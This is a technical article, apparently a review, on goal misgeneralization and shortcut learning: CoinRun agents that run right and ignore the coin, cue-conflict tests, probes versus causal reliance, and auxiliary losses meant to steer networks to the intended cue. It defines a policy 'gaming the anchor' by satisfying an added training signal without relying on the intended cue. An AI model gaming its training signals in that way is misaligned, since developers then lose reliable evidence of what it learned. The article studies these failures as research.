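# Added training signals that steer a policy toward the intended cue, and why their protection weakens

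## How a policy comes to rely on the wrong cue

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Its policy is the function that maps its observations to its actions. In most current systems, a neural network computes the policy. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction of change that raises expected reward fastest. In supervised learning, a network learns from labelled examples, and training uses the gradient to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

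Neither procedure specifies which part of the input the network should act on. Designers usually have one in mind, the intended cue, but training data often contain other features that accompany it. A policy that acts on one of these competing cues can score perfectly until that cue and the intended one stop appearing together. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to rate a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler.

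Developers can respond by adding a second training signal, called an anchor, that favours the intended cue. An anchor can be an auxiliary loss (an extra quantity that training minimises alongside the main objective, such as the error in predicting the goal's position), an extra reward, or a set of labels that mark the intended cue. Anchors can still fail. The network may encode the intended cue without using it, or come to depend on a different unwanted cue. It may also satisfy the added signal without behaving as the developers wanted, and later training may override the anchor's effect.

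### The CoinRun case

The best-known demonstration of the problem uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin gives the only reward. Memorising one route does not help, because a program generates a practically unlimited number of levels.

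In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. Each level had a coin worth 10 points, always beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random accessible places and ran the agents without further training. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

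This is called goal misgeneralization. Under new conditions, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. It also differs from a failure caused by a badly written reward, since CoinRun rewarded the agent only for getting the coin.

How often an agent collects the moved coin is a poor measure by itself, because an agent heading right can easily hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, therefore added a baseline. Over 50,000 levels with moved coins, their trained agent got the coin in 59.13%, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. They attributed the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one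 level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

A more direct check is to make the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues did this with their own CoinRun agents, which they had trained with a different algorithm. The agents earned almost the same reward as before, so they had been collecting coins only by chance. Agents that can see the coin may not behave exactly like agents that can't, however. Langosco and colleagues computed a similar invisible-coin baseline, and their agents missed the coin less often than the baseline predicted.

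"Run right" and "go to the wall" describe the agents' behavior in the training levels equally well, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The agents' network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The same network had thus learned two competing cues, one for acting and one for evaluating.

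A policy can come to rely on a competing cue even if that cue doesn't match the intended one perfectly. In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and training levels held twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. The problem persists with newer methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) documents agents that fail on simplified versions of Atari games they had mastered.

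### Why the reward cannot choose

Take two policies for CoinRun, one that seeks the coin and one that runs right. On every training level both end up at the coin and both collect 10 points. If R stands for average reward over the training levels, then

R(coin) = R(right).

The gradient comes from rewards on those same levels, so it does not favour the first policy over the second. More levels of the same kind would not help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for those where the true goal and its proxy reward different behaviour, and the original CoinRun training set has none. This is a case of underspecification, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines as a training procedure's ability to return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the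 training domain. The paper reports that such predictors behaved differently in deployment across medical imaging, language processing and other fields.

When cues fit the training data equally well, which one the policy learns depends on chance and inductive bias, according to Shah and colleagues. Chance includes the random starting values of the parameters. Inductive bias is the tendency of a given architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions sooner than others.

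Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, split the question into two measurable properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue is right. For a task with two labels, y = −1 or +1, and a cue with value z, they define it as

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)),

so a cue with ρ = 0.9 indicates the correct label nine times in ten. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They vary it in two ways. Amplification makes the cue's trace in the input larger or more repetitive, as when an object covers more pixels. Nesting buries the cue under nonlinear transformations that the network has to undo. With predictivity equal, their networks favoured the more available cue, and a large enough lead in availability could outweigh a deficit in predictivity.

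In CoinRun, both cues have a predictivity of 1 during training, so which one the policy relies on depends on availability. The coin occupies few pixels, and the network has to find it and turn its position into a movement, whereas running right requires much the same action everywhere. This explanation is plausible but partly after the fact, since Langosco and colleagues saw their agents learn the rightward rule and inferred that it was easier to learn.

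Even for simple cues, availability is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained maze agents to reach coloured shapes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. In their experiments, shape tended to matter more than colour, and crosses mattered more than any other feature. Both teams used convolutional networks, the standard design for images. The results presumably differ because of details of the objects and the training, so a designer cannot rely on intuition to identify the cue a policy will pick up.

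### Reliance and decodability

To check whether a policy has learned the intended cue, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations (the values of its internal units). The cue's decodability is how well a simple probe can predict it. Decodability differs from reliance, which is how much the policy's behaviour changes when someone changes the cue and holds all else fixed.

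A toy network makes the gap plain. Suppose the last layer before the output has two units. Unit c is +1 when the coin lies to the right and −1 when it lies to the left. Unit r is +1 when the level continues to the right. The agent moves right whenever

0 × c + 1 × r > 0.

A probe can read the coin's direction from c without error, but the agent does not rely on c. It still moves right when c is flipped from +1 to −1 and r stays the same. If the coin is always to the right in training, no reward will push the weight on c away from zero.

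Real networks behave similarly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, drew handwritten digits in strokes filled with texture. They represented the images with ten fixed sets of features, most of them from pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top. When the texture matched the digit at chance level during training, the classifier identified 58.9% of digits on images where texture and digit disagreed. When the texture always matched, it identified 0.5% and followed the texture 97.5% of the time. The features were the same in both cases, so the information about the digit was still available. An ordinary test would have favoured the wrong classifier, because on images that kept the training correlation, the one that followed texture scored 98.7% and the other scored 61.7%.

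Intervening inside a language model gives a similar result. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that detects truthfulness in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, and split those activations into thousands of separate features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most heavily were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of answers, while deleting features important only to the probe flipped 6% and deleting random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller on held-out data, at 12.2% against 8.5%, so the order of the effects is better established than the size of the gap.

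A probe can succeed on activations the model does not use and do poorly on activations it does use. In an image model trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a probe could read the count accurately from final-layer activations, though altering them did not affect the answer. Altering middle-layer activations did affect the answer, though the count was barely readable from them. In experiments on sentences, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found similar probe accuracy for properties such as tense whether or not the training task required them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly treats a successful probe as evidence only that information is present.

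The behavior of CoinRun agents is better understood than what they encode. *Understanding RL Vision* examined one such network and found an internal feature that responds to coins. When the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, its estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98%. Yet on levels from a slightly different version of the game, where the coin has been moved, the same network ignores the coin and runs right.

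Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reached the opposite conclusion about their own agent, that its internal state does not represent the coin at all. They trained a second policy to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. Given the raw image, this helper asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's second-to-last layer, it asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). This evidence is indirect, because the helper did well by asking near ledges and so may have had little use for the coin even if the layer encoded it. The two studies also looked at different layers of different networks, and their findings are compatible if a network detects the coin early on and discards that information before choosing an action.

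### The cue-conflict test

Measuring which cue a policy relies on requires inputs for which the intended and competing cues point to different actions. In a cue-conflict test, the experimenter presents such inputs and records which cue the policy follows. The method became standard in image recognition after *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested classifiers on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface. When shown a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard network gave 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant", and none of its top three answers was a cat.

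The usual summary of such a test is the shape bias,

n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s counts the answers that match the shape and n_t those that match the texture. The fraction leaves out every answer that matches neither. A network that gives five shape answers and five texture answers on a hundred images gets the same 0.5 as one that gives fifty of each. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds a complaint about the standard set of 1,280 images, in which shape and texture are often imperfectly separated.

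*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that a forced choice between two cues confuses how salient a cue is with how much the network depends on it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) accept this distinction in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. A conflict shows which cue the network follows, but the network may still use the other cue on ordinary images. The alternative is to suppress one cue at a time and measure the loss of accuracy, but blurring a texture and distorting a shape may destroy different amounts of useful information. Earlier suppression studies had found that networks depend more on shape. When Jiang and colleagues compared blurring and distortion at equal estimated losses of useful information, all five convolutional networks they tested depended more on texture.

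It makes sense to run both kinds of test on a policy, as Park and colleagues do with separate sets of matched, conflicting and suppressed images. Researchers have run both on CoinRun. Moving the coin creates a conflict, but only when the coin and the right-hand end require different moves, which is why a blind baseline still collects more than half the coins. Making the coin invisible suppresses the cue. The two results agree closely enough to establish that the standard agent hardly relies on the coin.

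### The form of an anchored objective

An anchor changes the quantity that training maximises. In general form,

J = R + λA,

where R is the expected task reward, A is the policy's score on the anchor, and λ, the anchor weight, sets how much that score counts. If A is itself a reward, J is a mixed reward. Supervised learning uses the same form with losses in place of rewards, and training minimises the sum. Added terms of this kind are routine. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues trained with a bonus, weighted at 0.01, for keeping their choice of actions varied. That bonus is no anchor, because it does not depend on which cue the policy follows.

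For the two CoinRun policies, the anchored objective gives

J(coin) − J(right) = [R(coin) − R(right)] + λ[A(coin) − A(right)].

The first bracket is zero on the training levels, so any positive λ favours the coin-seeker if it scores higher on the anchor. If running right scores just as well on the anchor, the second bracket is also zero and the two policies tie again. A policy that scores well on the anchor without relying on the intended cue is gaming the anchor.

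The problem is harder when the competing cue earns more task reward than the intended one. Suppose running right earned 10 points and seeking the coin earned 9.6, while the anchor scored the two policies at 0.2 and 1.0. For seeking the coin to have the higher total, the anchor's weight λ would have to exceed 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Even then, training still has to reach that policy, and the task reward provides little gradient once a shortcut works.

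Designers can attach an anchor at five places, which CoinRun can illustrate:

- Input attributions. An attribution map estimates how much each part of the image influenced the output. The anchor penalises influence from anywhere except the coin, and it is only as good as the map.
- Internal representation. The anchor pays for activations that encode the coin's position, or penalises those that reveal the distance to the end wall. This acts on decodability, and reliance may or may not follow.
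- Dependence of the output on the evidence. The anchor pays when the action changes with the coin's position and stays the same under irrelevant changes. Here the designers score reliance itself, on whatever changes they thought to include.
- Intermediate decisions. The policy first reports where the coin is or which way it will head, and the anchor scores that report. The final action may still ignore it.
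- Training examples. The designers add levels in which the coin lies away from the right-hand end, so that the task reward itself separates the two policies. The share of such levels then plays the part of λ.

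## Supervising where the model looks

An anchor that acts on where a network looks needs a measure of how much the network depends on each part of its input. One measure is an attribution map, which estimates each part's influence on the output. Another is the attention weights that many networks compute, which control how much each part contributes to later layers. Attention weights are a less direct measure because later layers can still discard highly weighted parts.

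### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input value. If a slight change in a pixel's brightness would change the output a lot, the gradient at that pixel is large. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this into an anchor for classifiers. Someone first marks which input values d should not matter for each training example n. The mask A_nd is 1 for those values and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

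L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k for that example. The second term is the anchor. It sums the log-probabilities over the classes, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to each marked input value, and adds up the squares of these gradients. The third term is a routine penalty that keeps the network's parameters θ small. Because the anchor contains a gradient, each training step has to compute the gradient of a gradient.

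A two-input classifier shows the effect. Let x₁ be the intended cue and x₂ the competing cue, each +1 or −1, and let the probability of the positive class be

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the cues always agree in training, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the classification loss. The weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give the correct class a probability of 0.98. Now mark x₂ as irrelevant. The penalty on each example works out as (1 − 2p)²w₂², which is 0 for the first pair of weights, 3.7 for the second and 14.9 for the third. Any positive λ₁ therefore favours the classifier that uses x₁ alone.

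Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant regions rather than enlarge them in relevant ones, because a good classifier can have small gradients even for relevant inputs when an example lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. λ₁ is also hard to set, because developers usually tune such numbers on held-out data, which here contain the same misleading correlation. They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size, which meant λ₁ = 1,000 in most of their experiments. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference to the network, but a far larger value reduced its accuracy to chance.

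The main test added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. Without the squares marked as irrelevant, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With them marked, it matched the roughly 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits. In a smaller experiment with coloured grids, two rules fitted the data equally well, and the network always learned the same one. Penalising the pixels behind that rule made it learn the other. This took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

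These results are clear, but they come from small networks, and the experimenters knew exactly where the competing cue was. For cases where its location is unknown, Ross and colleagues proposed training one network, marking the inputs it depended on most, and training another that has to avoid them. On the digits, one round of this recovered normal accuracy. A person still has to decide which of the resulting networks gets its answers right for good reasons.

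A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. A network's output could stay flat across a range of shades of the grey square and then jump. Its gradient would be near zero almost everywhere, although replacing one shade with another could still change the answer. Such a network would satisfy the added training signal while still relying on the square.

### Human gaze as a label for policies

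Marking pixels by hand is impractical for a policy that receives thousands of frames. In imitation learning, where a policy learns from recorded demonstrations, an eye tracker can produce the labels while the demonstrator works. The basic method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each frame, but it is prone to picking up competing cues. If a brake indicator on the dashboard is in view, the policy may learn to brake when the indicator is lit and ignore the traffic light.

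Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use gaze to discourage this. For each frame they build a mask g, with a bright blob where the person was looking and fainter, wider blobs for the gaze in nearby frames. They include later frames because people often look at an object just before it becomes important. They then take the final activations of the policy's image encoder, average their absolute sizes at each position, normalise the result and enlarge it to the size of the image. This gives a map of where the encoder is most active. The full loss is

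L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) Σ_i ‖φ(ψ(o_i)) − g_i‖²,

where L_BC is the error in predicting actions, o_i is a frame, ψ is the encoder, φ is the step that turns activations into a map, N is the number of frames and M the number of pixels in a mask. The weight λ was 10 for Atari games and 0.0001 for driving. The policy needs no gaze data once training is over.

The paper offers a proof that this can make a policy immune to competing cues under two strict conditions. The demonstrator's gaze must not depend on those cues, and the gaze map alone must be enough to reconstruct the encoder's activations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people do get distracted, and they deliberately give up the second condition because an encoder that kept only the gaze map would discard information the policy needs. The guarantee therefore does not cover the method they tested. An encoder can be active in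 the right place and still carry the wrong information there, since each unit in its final layer also receives input from the surrounding area.

The tests used 15 Atari games, each in a normal version and a "confounded" version whose images also displayed the previous action. Because players often repeat actions, a policy can predict the demonstrations well by copying the displayed action, but it then plays badly. The researchers trained eight policies for each method on each game. On average, GABRIL scored 13.0% above behaviour cloning in the normal games and 27.1% above it in the confounded ones, where it came out ahead in 14 of the 15. The next best method with an added gaze loss gained 5.2% and 12.8%. The 179% in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods, not its score with theirs. In CARLA, a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by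 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

The larger gain in the confounded games suggests that gaze reduces reliance on the displayed action, but much of the loss in score remained. In Qbert, the confounder cut behaviour cloning's score by 58%, from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL's by 37%, from 9,306 to 5,840. In DemonAttack, the losses were nearly equal, at 64% and 61%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that their method is not designed for cases where a policy infers its previous action from a sequence of frames and repeats it.

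### Maps from the agent itself

A reinforcement learning agent has no demonstrator whose gaze could be recorded. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) instead takes labels from the agent's own attribution maps. Its agents include a Q-network, which estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a when the image is s. A variant of the input gradient shows which pixels most influence that estimate. The method keeps the highest-scoring pixels as a mask M and adds two losses.

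The consistency term is

L_C = E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²],

where s ⊙ M is the image with everything outside the mask blacked out and E is the average over training examples. The term is small when the estimate stays the same without the other pixels. Training adds it, with a weight λ, to the usual loss for the Q-network.

The self-supervised term is

L_SL = E[BCE(D(f(τ(s)), a), M)].

Here τ blends the image with an unrelated photograph, f is the encoder, D is a small added network trained to reconstruct the mask, and BCE is the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. D can reconstruct the mask well only if the encoder preserves the location of the important pixels despite the blended photograph. The two terms are meant to reinforce each other, since sharper maps provide better targets for learning features, which in turn lead to sharper maps.

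Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk, against a fixed background, then replaced the background with video. In the harder version, which also removed the ground and shadows, their agents averaged 748 points, compared with 468 for the best rival method and 125 for the unmodified algorithm. Combining the two terms worked much better than using either alone, which gave 362 points for consistency and 375 for self-supervision.

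However, this procedure does not identify the intended cue. It assumes that the agent's early maps are reasonably good. If an agent already depends on a competing cue, the mask will contain that cue and the consistency term will strengthen the dependence. For a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin, the mask would probably leave the coin out. The evaluation did not test for this problem, because a cue-conflict test needs a cue that points to a different action, and the new backgrounds were only distractions. The results are good evidence that the method helps an agent resist clutter, but little evidence about how it would choose between two cues that both predict reward.

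### The test with random cues

The strongest evidence against this type of anchor comes from visual question answering, in which a network answers a question about an image. Such networks often rely on the question's wording, for example by answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this habit by making different answers common in training and in the test. For questions that begin "What sport", the usual answer might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test.

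Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, addressed this with human attention maps for 6% of the data. The maps came from people who had sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer. For each region r of an image, the method computes an importance α_r by summing the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. It then looks for pairs of regions that the network and the human map rank in opposite orders, and minimises

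L = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λL_task

over those pairs, where L_task is the ordinary loss for answering questions. Test accuracy on VQA-CPv2 rose from 39.49% to 46.73%. A related method of the same year, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), penalised the network when an unimportant region influenced the correct answer more than an important one. It also penalised cases where the region that best supported the correct answer supported a wrong one even more.

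Selvaraju and colleagues also applied their ranking loss to the network's attention weights, and accuracy stayed at 39.37%. They found that the importance of a region as measured by gradients had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the actual effect of hiding it, compared with only 0.10 for attention. The network could learn to attend to the right region without using it, and keep answering from the question.

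Supervising gradients seemed to have closed that gap. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) then retrained both methods with bad labels. One version inverted the human scores, so that the loss favoured the regions people had considered least important. Another gave each region a random score, and a third drew new random scores in every epoch (each pass through the training data). The table gives percentage accuracy on VQA-CPv2, averaged over five runs.

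| Cues used in training | HINT, training set | HINT, test set | SCR, training set | SCR, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base network) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

Bad cues worked as well as good ones. There was no significant difference between the versions of either method (every p-value was at least 0.3), but all of them differed clearly from the base network. The version with human cues and each version with bad cues were also both right or both wrong on about nine questions in ten.

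Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the losses acted as general regularisers, which stopped the network from fitting the training data so closely. Accuracy on the training set fell by 8 to 14 points, and the network gave its habitual answers less often, which helps when different answers are common in the test. In VQA-CPv2, "no" is the more common answer to yes-or-no questions in training and "yes" is more common in the test. Almost all of the gain came from these questions, on which HINT raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2%. Accuracy on counting questions, which depend heavily on the image, rose from 12.0% to 13.8% with HINT and fell slightly with SCR.

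To test their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues devised a loss that uses no image labels. It pushes the network's score for every possible answer towards zero, including the correct one:

L = BCE(P, correct answers) + λ · BCE(P, 0),

where P is the network's list of scores. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training examples, it reached 48.9% on the test, about the same as the two methods it imitated. On the ordinary version of the dataset, where the common answers do not change, the base network scored 64.4%, both HINT and SCR scored 61.3%, and the new loss scored 62.6%. If the anchors had made the networks use the image properly, accuracy should have held up there too.

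Human labels slightly changed which regions the networks relied on, but this change did not produce the gain in accuracy. Even with human labels, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. These shares were higher with bad labels.

The VQA-CPv2 benchmark was part of the problem. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that a standard network answered 36% of questions correctly without relying on the relevant image regions, and 14% correctly while relying on them. Reich and Schultz built a stricter test that keeps the question but changes the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the answer changes too. On this test, correct answers without proper reliance dropped to about 4%, and the network's overall accuracy was 16%. Training on cleaner descriptions of the objects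 in each image raised overall accuracy to 64%, without any loss term on attribution maps. Noise in the intended cue may therefore explain part of the apparent preference for the wrong one.

### When the labels do help

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) looked for a form of supervision that passes the random-cue test. Their method combines two losses on attribution maps with two that train on partly masked images. One attribution loss pushes the scores of unimportant regions towards zero, much as Ross and colleagues had done. The other treats the network's map and the human one as vectors and pushes them to point in the same direction.

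On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact labels, VisFIS raised test accuracy under changed answer frequencies from the base network's 36.8% to 43.8%. With random labels, VisFIS scored 33.3%, which is worse than no supervision. The order was the same on two datasets of real photographs, though the gains were smaller. In the same trials, losses in the style of HINT and SCR scored 38.0% and 37.3% on CLEVR-XAI, below the 39.1% scored by the best method without human labels, which hid random parts of the image during training.

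The comparison with random hiding is more informative than the one with random labels. Some of the VisFIS losses do harm when the labels are wrong, for instance by training the network to be unsure when the important objects are in view. A network trained on random labels can therefore be expected to fall below the base network, and that comparison makes human labels look more valuable than they are. Compared with random hiding, human labels added 4.7 points. The benefit shrank to about one point for LXMERT, a stronger pretrained network that already scored 73.8%.

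The form of the loss evidently matters. The alignment loss on its own brought accuracy to 41.6%, although it has the same aim as HINT and uses the same kind of gradient. Ying and colleagues also found that, across individual answers, a human-like map went with a correct answer only if the map was faithful, meaning that hiding or keeping the regions it highlighted changed the network's confidence. Among the most faithful maps, answers were correct about 90% of the time when the map best matched human judgement and about 12.5% of the time when it matched worst. Among unfaithful maps, resemblance to human judgement made no difference. These are correlations, but they fit the failure of attention supervision in HINT.

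The VisFIS results are also a reason not to treat human-like maps as proof of success. The complete VisFIS network matched the human maps less closely than the base network did (22.7 against 28.8) but was far more accurate. Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary test accuracy alone predicted accuracy under changed conditions just as well as it did when combined with measures of "right reasons".

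### The control that gaze methods need

Any method of this kind needs a control run with the same loss and loss weight but with labels unrelated to the task. For gaze, the best control is probably to shuffle the maps so that each frame gets one recorded for a different frame. The shuffled maps keep their usual size and sharpness but no longer indicate what mattered in the frame. Any gain that remains after shuffling comes from regularisation.

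Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not run this control for GABRIL, but they did compare GABRIL with OREO, which randomly hides objects during training and does not use gaze. Both methods gained 13.0% in the normal Atari games, so regularisation could account for all of GABRIL's benefit there. In the confounded games, OREO gained 11.3% and GABRIL gained 27.1%. The larger gain is some evidence that gaze helps when a strong competing cue is present, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure that gaze is the cause.

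More recent work applies gaze to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) penalises the difference between the model's attention and the output of a program that predicts human gaze. Average success on simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8% with a penalty weight of 0.001, but was 82.2% with a weight of 0.01 and fell to 41.6% with a weight of 10. The ablations varied this weight but not the source of the gaze. *Gaze-VLM* (2025), which applies a similar loss to models that interpret first-person video, reports that the overlap between attention and human gaze rose from 42% to 68%. This confirms that the loss brings attention closer to human gaze, but it does not measure how much the model relies on what it attends to,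 and HINT's results show that attention and reliance can differ widely.

Real gaze can also be a poor label. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compares devices for recording demonstrations and finds that training with gaze from some of them produced worse policies than training without gaze. This is likely because certain devices make people watch the robot's hand instead of the goal, and the policy already has the hand's position.

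*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to providing the missing control. The study recorded the gaze of people operating a robot and trained policies with four kinds of attention target. Over six real-world tasks with 100 trials each, policies trained without a target succeeded 59.5% of the time. Targets that spread attention evenly over the image lowered this to 49.5%, and targets fixed on the centre lowered it to 55.5%. Predicted gaze raised it to 67.2% and real gaze to 73.5%. Simply redirecting attention does not explain these gains. But an even spread and a fixed centre are both unlike gaze, which is concentrated and moves from frame to frame, and the study did not test shuffled gaze.

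It is also unclear whether the gaze signal protected these policies from competing cues or just made them better in general. Pani and colleagues tested policies on 18 tasks, both under familiar conditions and with moved objects, altered appearances or new distractors. Under the changed conditions, performance fell 15.5 percentage points for the ordinary policies, from 55.8% to 40.3%, and 16.5 points for the policies with gaze, from 66.8% to 50.3%.

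## Training the internal representation to carry or hide a cue

Attribution maps and gaze labels influence which parts of the input a network focuses on, while other anchors change what its internal activations contain. One method adds a loss that makes the network encode the intended cue. Another makes the competing cue harder to find or use.

### Adding a prediction head

Suppose an encoder f turns an observation o into activations h = f(o), and a policy head π(a | h) turns those activations into an action. To make h carry the intended cue c, developers attach a second small output, an auxiliary head g, that predicts c from the same activations. Training then minimises

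L = L_task + λ · CE(g(h), c),

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting categories. The gradient of the second term passes through g into the encoder and changes f until c is easy to predict from h. Developers discard g after training.

The policy head does not appear in the second term, so that term's gradient with respect to the head's parameters is zero. The loss can therefore make h encode the cue without training the policy to use it. The toy network described earlier, which encoded the coin's direction but gave it a weight of zero, would satisfy such a loss perfectly. An auxiliary head is more promising when earning reward requires the cue but the policy has failed to learn it.

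### Experiments with hidden automata

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses tasks built so that the experimenter knows exactly what the network should encode. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it receives symbols. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent picks the next symbol with probability 0.5; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it controls the current step and how much time remains, but never the state. The reward is 1 if the episode ends in an accepting state (for parity, an even count) and 0 otherwise.

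Because the automaton is known, Allchin could compute the best achievable success rate by working backwards from the end. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left. V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others, and

V(q, r) = p · max_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) · mean_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1),

where p is the chance that the agent controls a step and δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a. The reported reward is the agent's success rate divided by this optimum, so 1.0 is perfect play. Random play scores 0.67 on parity. The second measure is the probe gap: the accuracy of a linear probe for the state, minus the accuracy of always guessing the commonest state.

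The agents used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. With full supervision, the same kind of network predicted the state perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So a low probe gap after reinforcement learning means that the network didn't learn the state, even though it could have represented it.

Allchin then added a loss for predicting the true state. He calls this loss privileged because a developer would not normally have labels for the true state. The table covers tasks in which the agent succeeds if the symbols form a binary number divisible by k. Allchin trained all the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged the figures over five runs.

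| k | Reward without the state loss | Change in reward with it | Probe gap without it | Share of the probe gap reached with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 0.36 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 0.24 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 0.30 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.33 | 55% |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 0.19 | 31% |

For k = 2 and k = 3, the loss added almost nothing, because the agents had already learned most of the state from reward alone. At k = 11, it nearly doubled the reward. The trend in between was uneven, and runs of the same task varied widely.

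Better or longer training can sometimes replace the state loss. With A2C, a weaker algorithm, agents on the k = 3 task scored 0.51 with a probe gap of 0.02. Five times as much training raised the score to 0.95 and the probe gap to 0.34, close to the 0.36 that the state loss produced. On parity, the extra training left reward at the level of random play and the probe gap at 0.02.

Allchin's tentative explanation for parity is that reward carries almost no information about early choices. A single random symbol later in the episode makes an even and an odd count equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Until the agent learns to react to later symbols, an early choice affects the outcome only if the agent also controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

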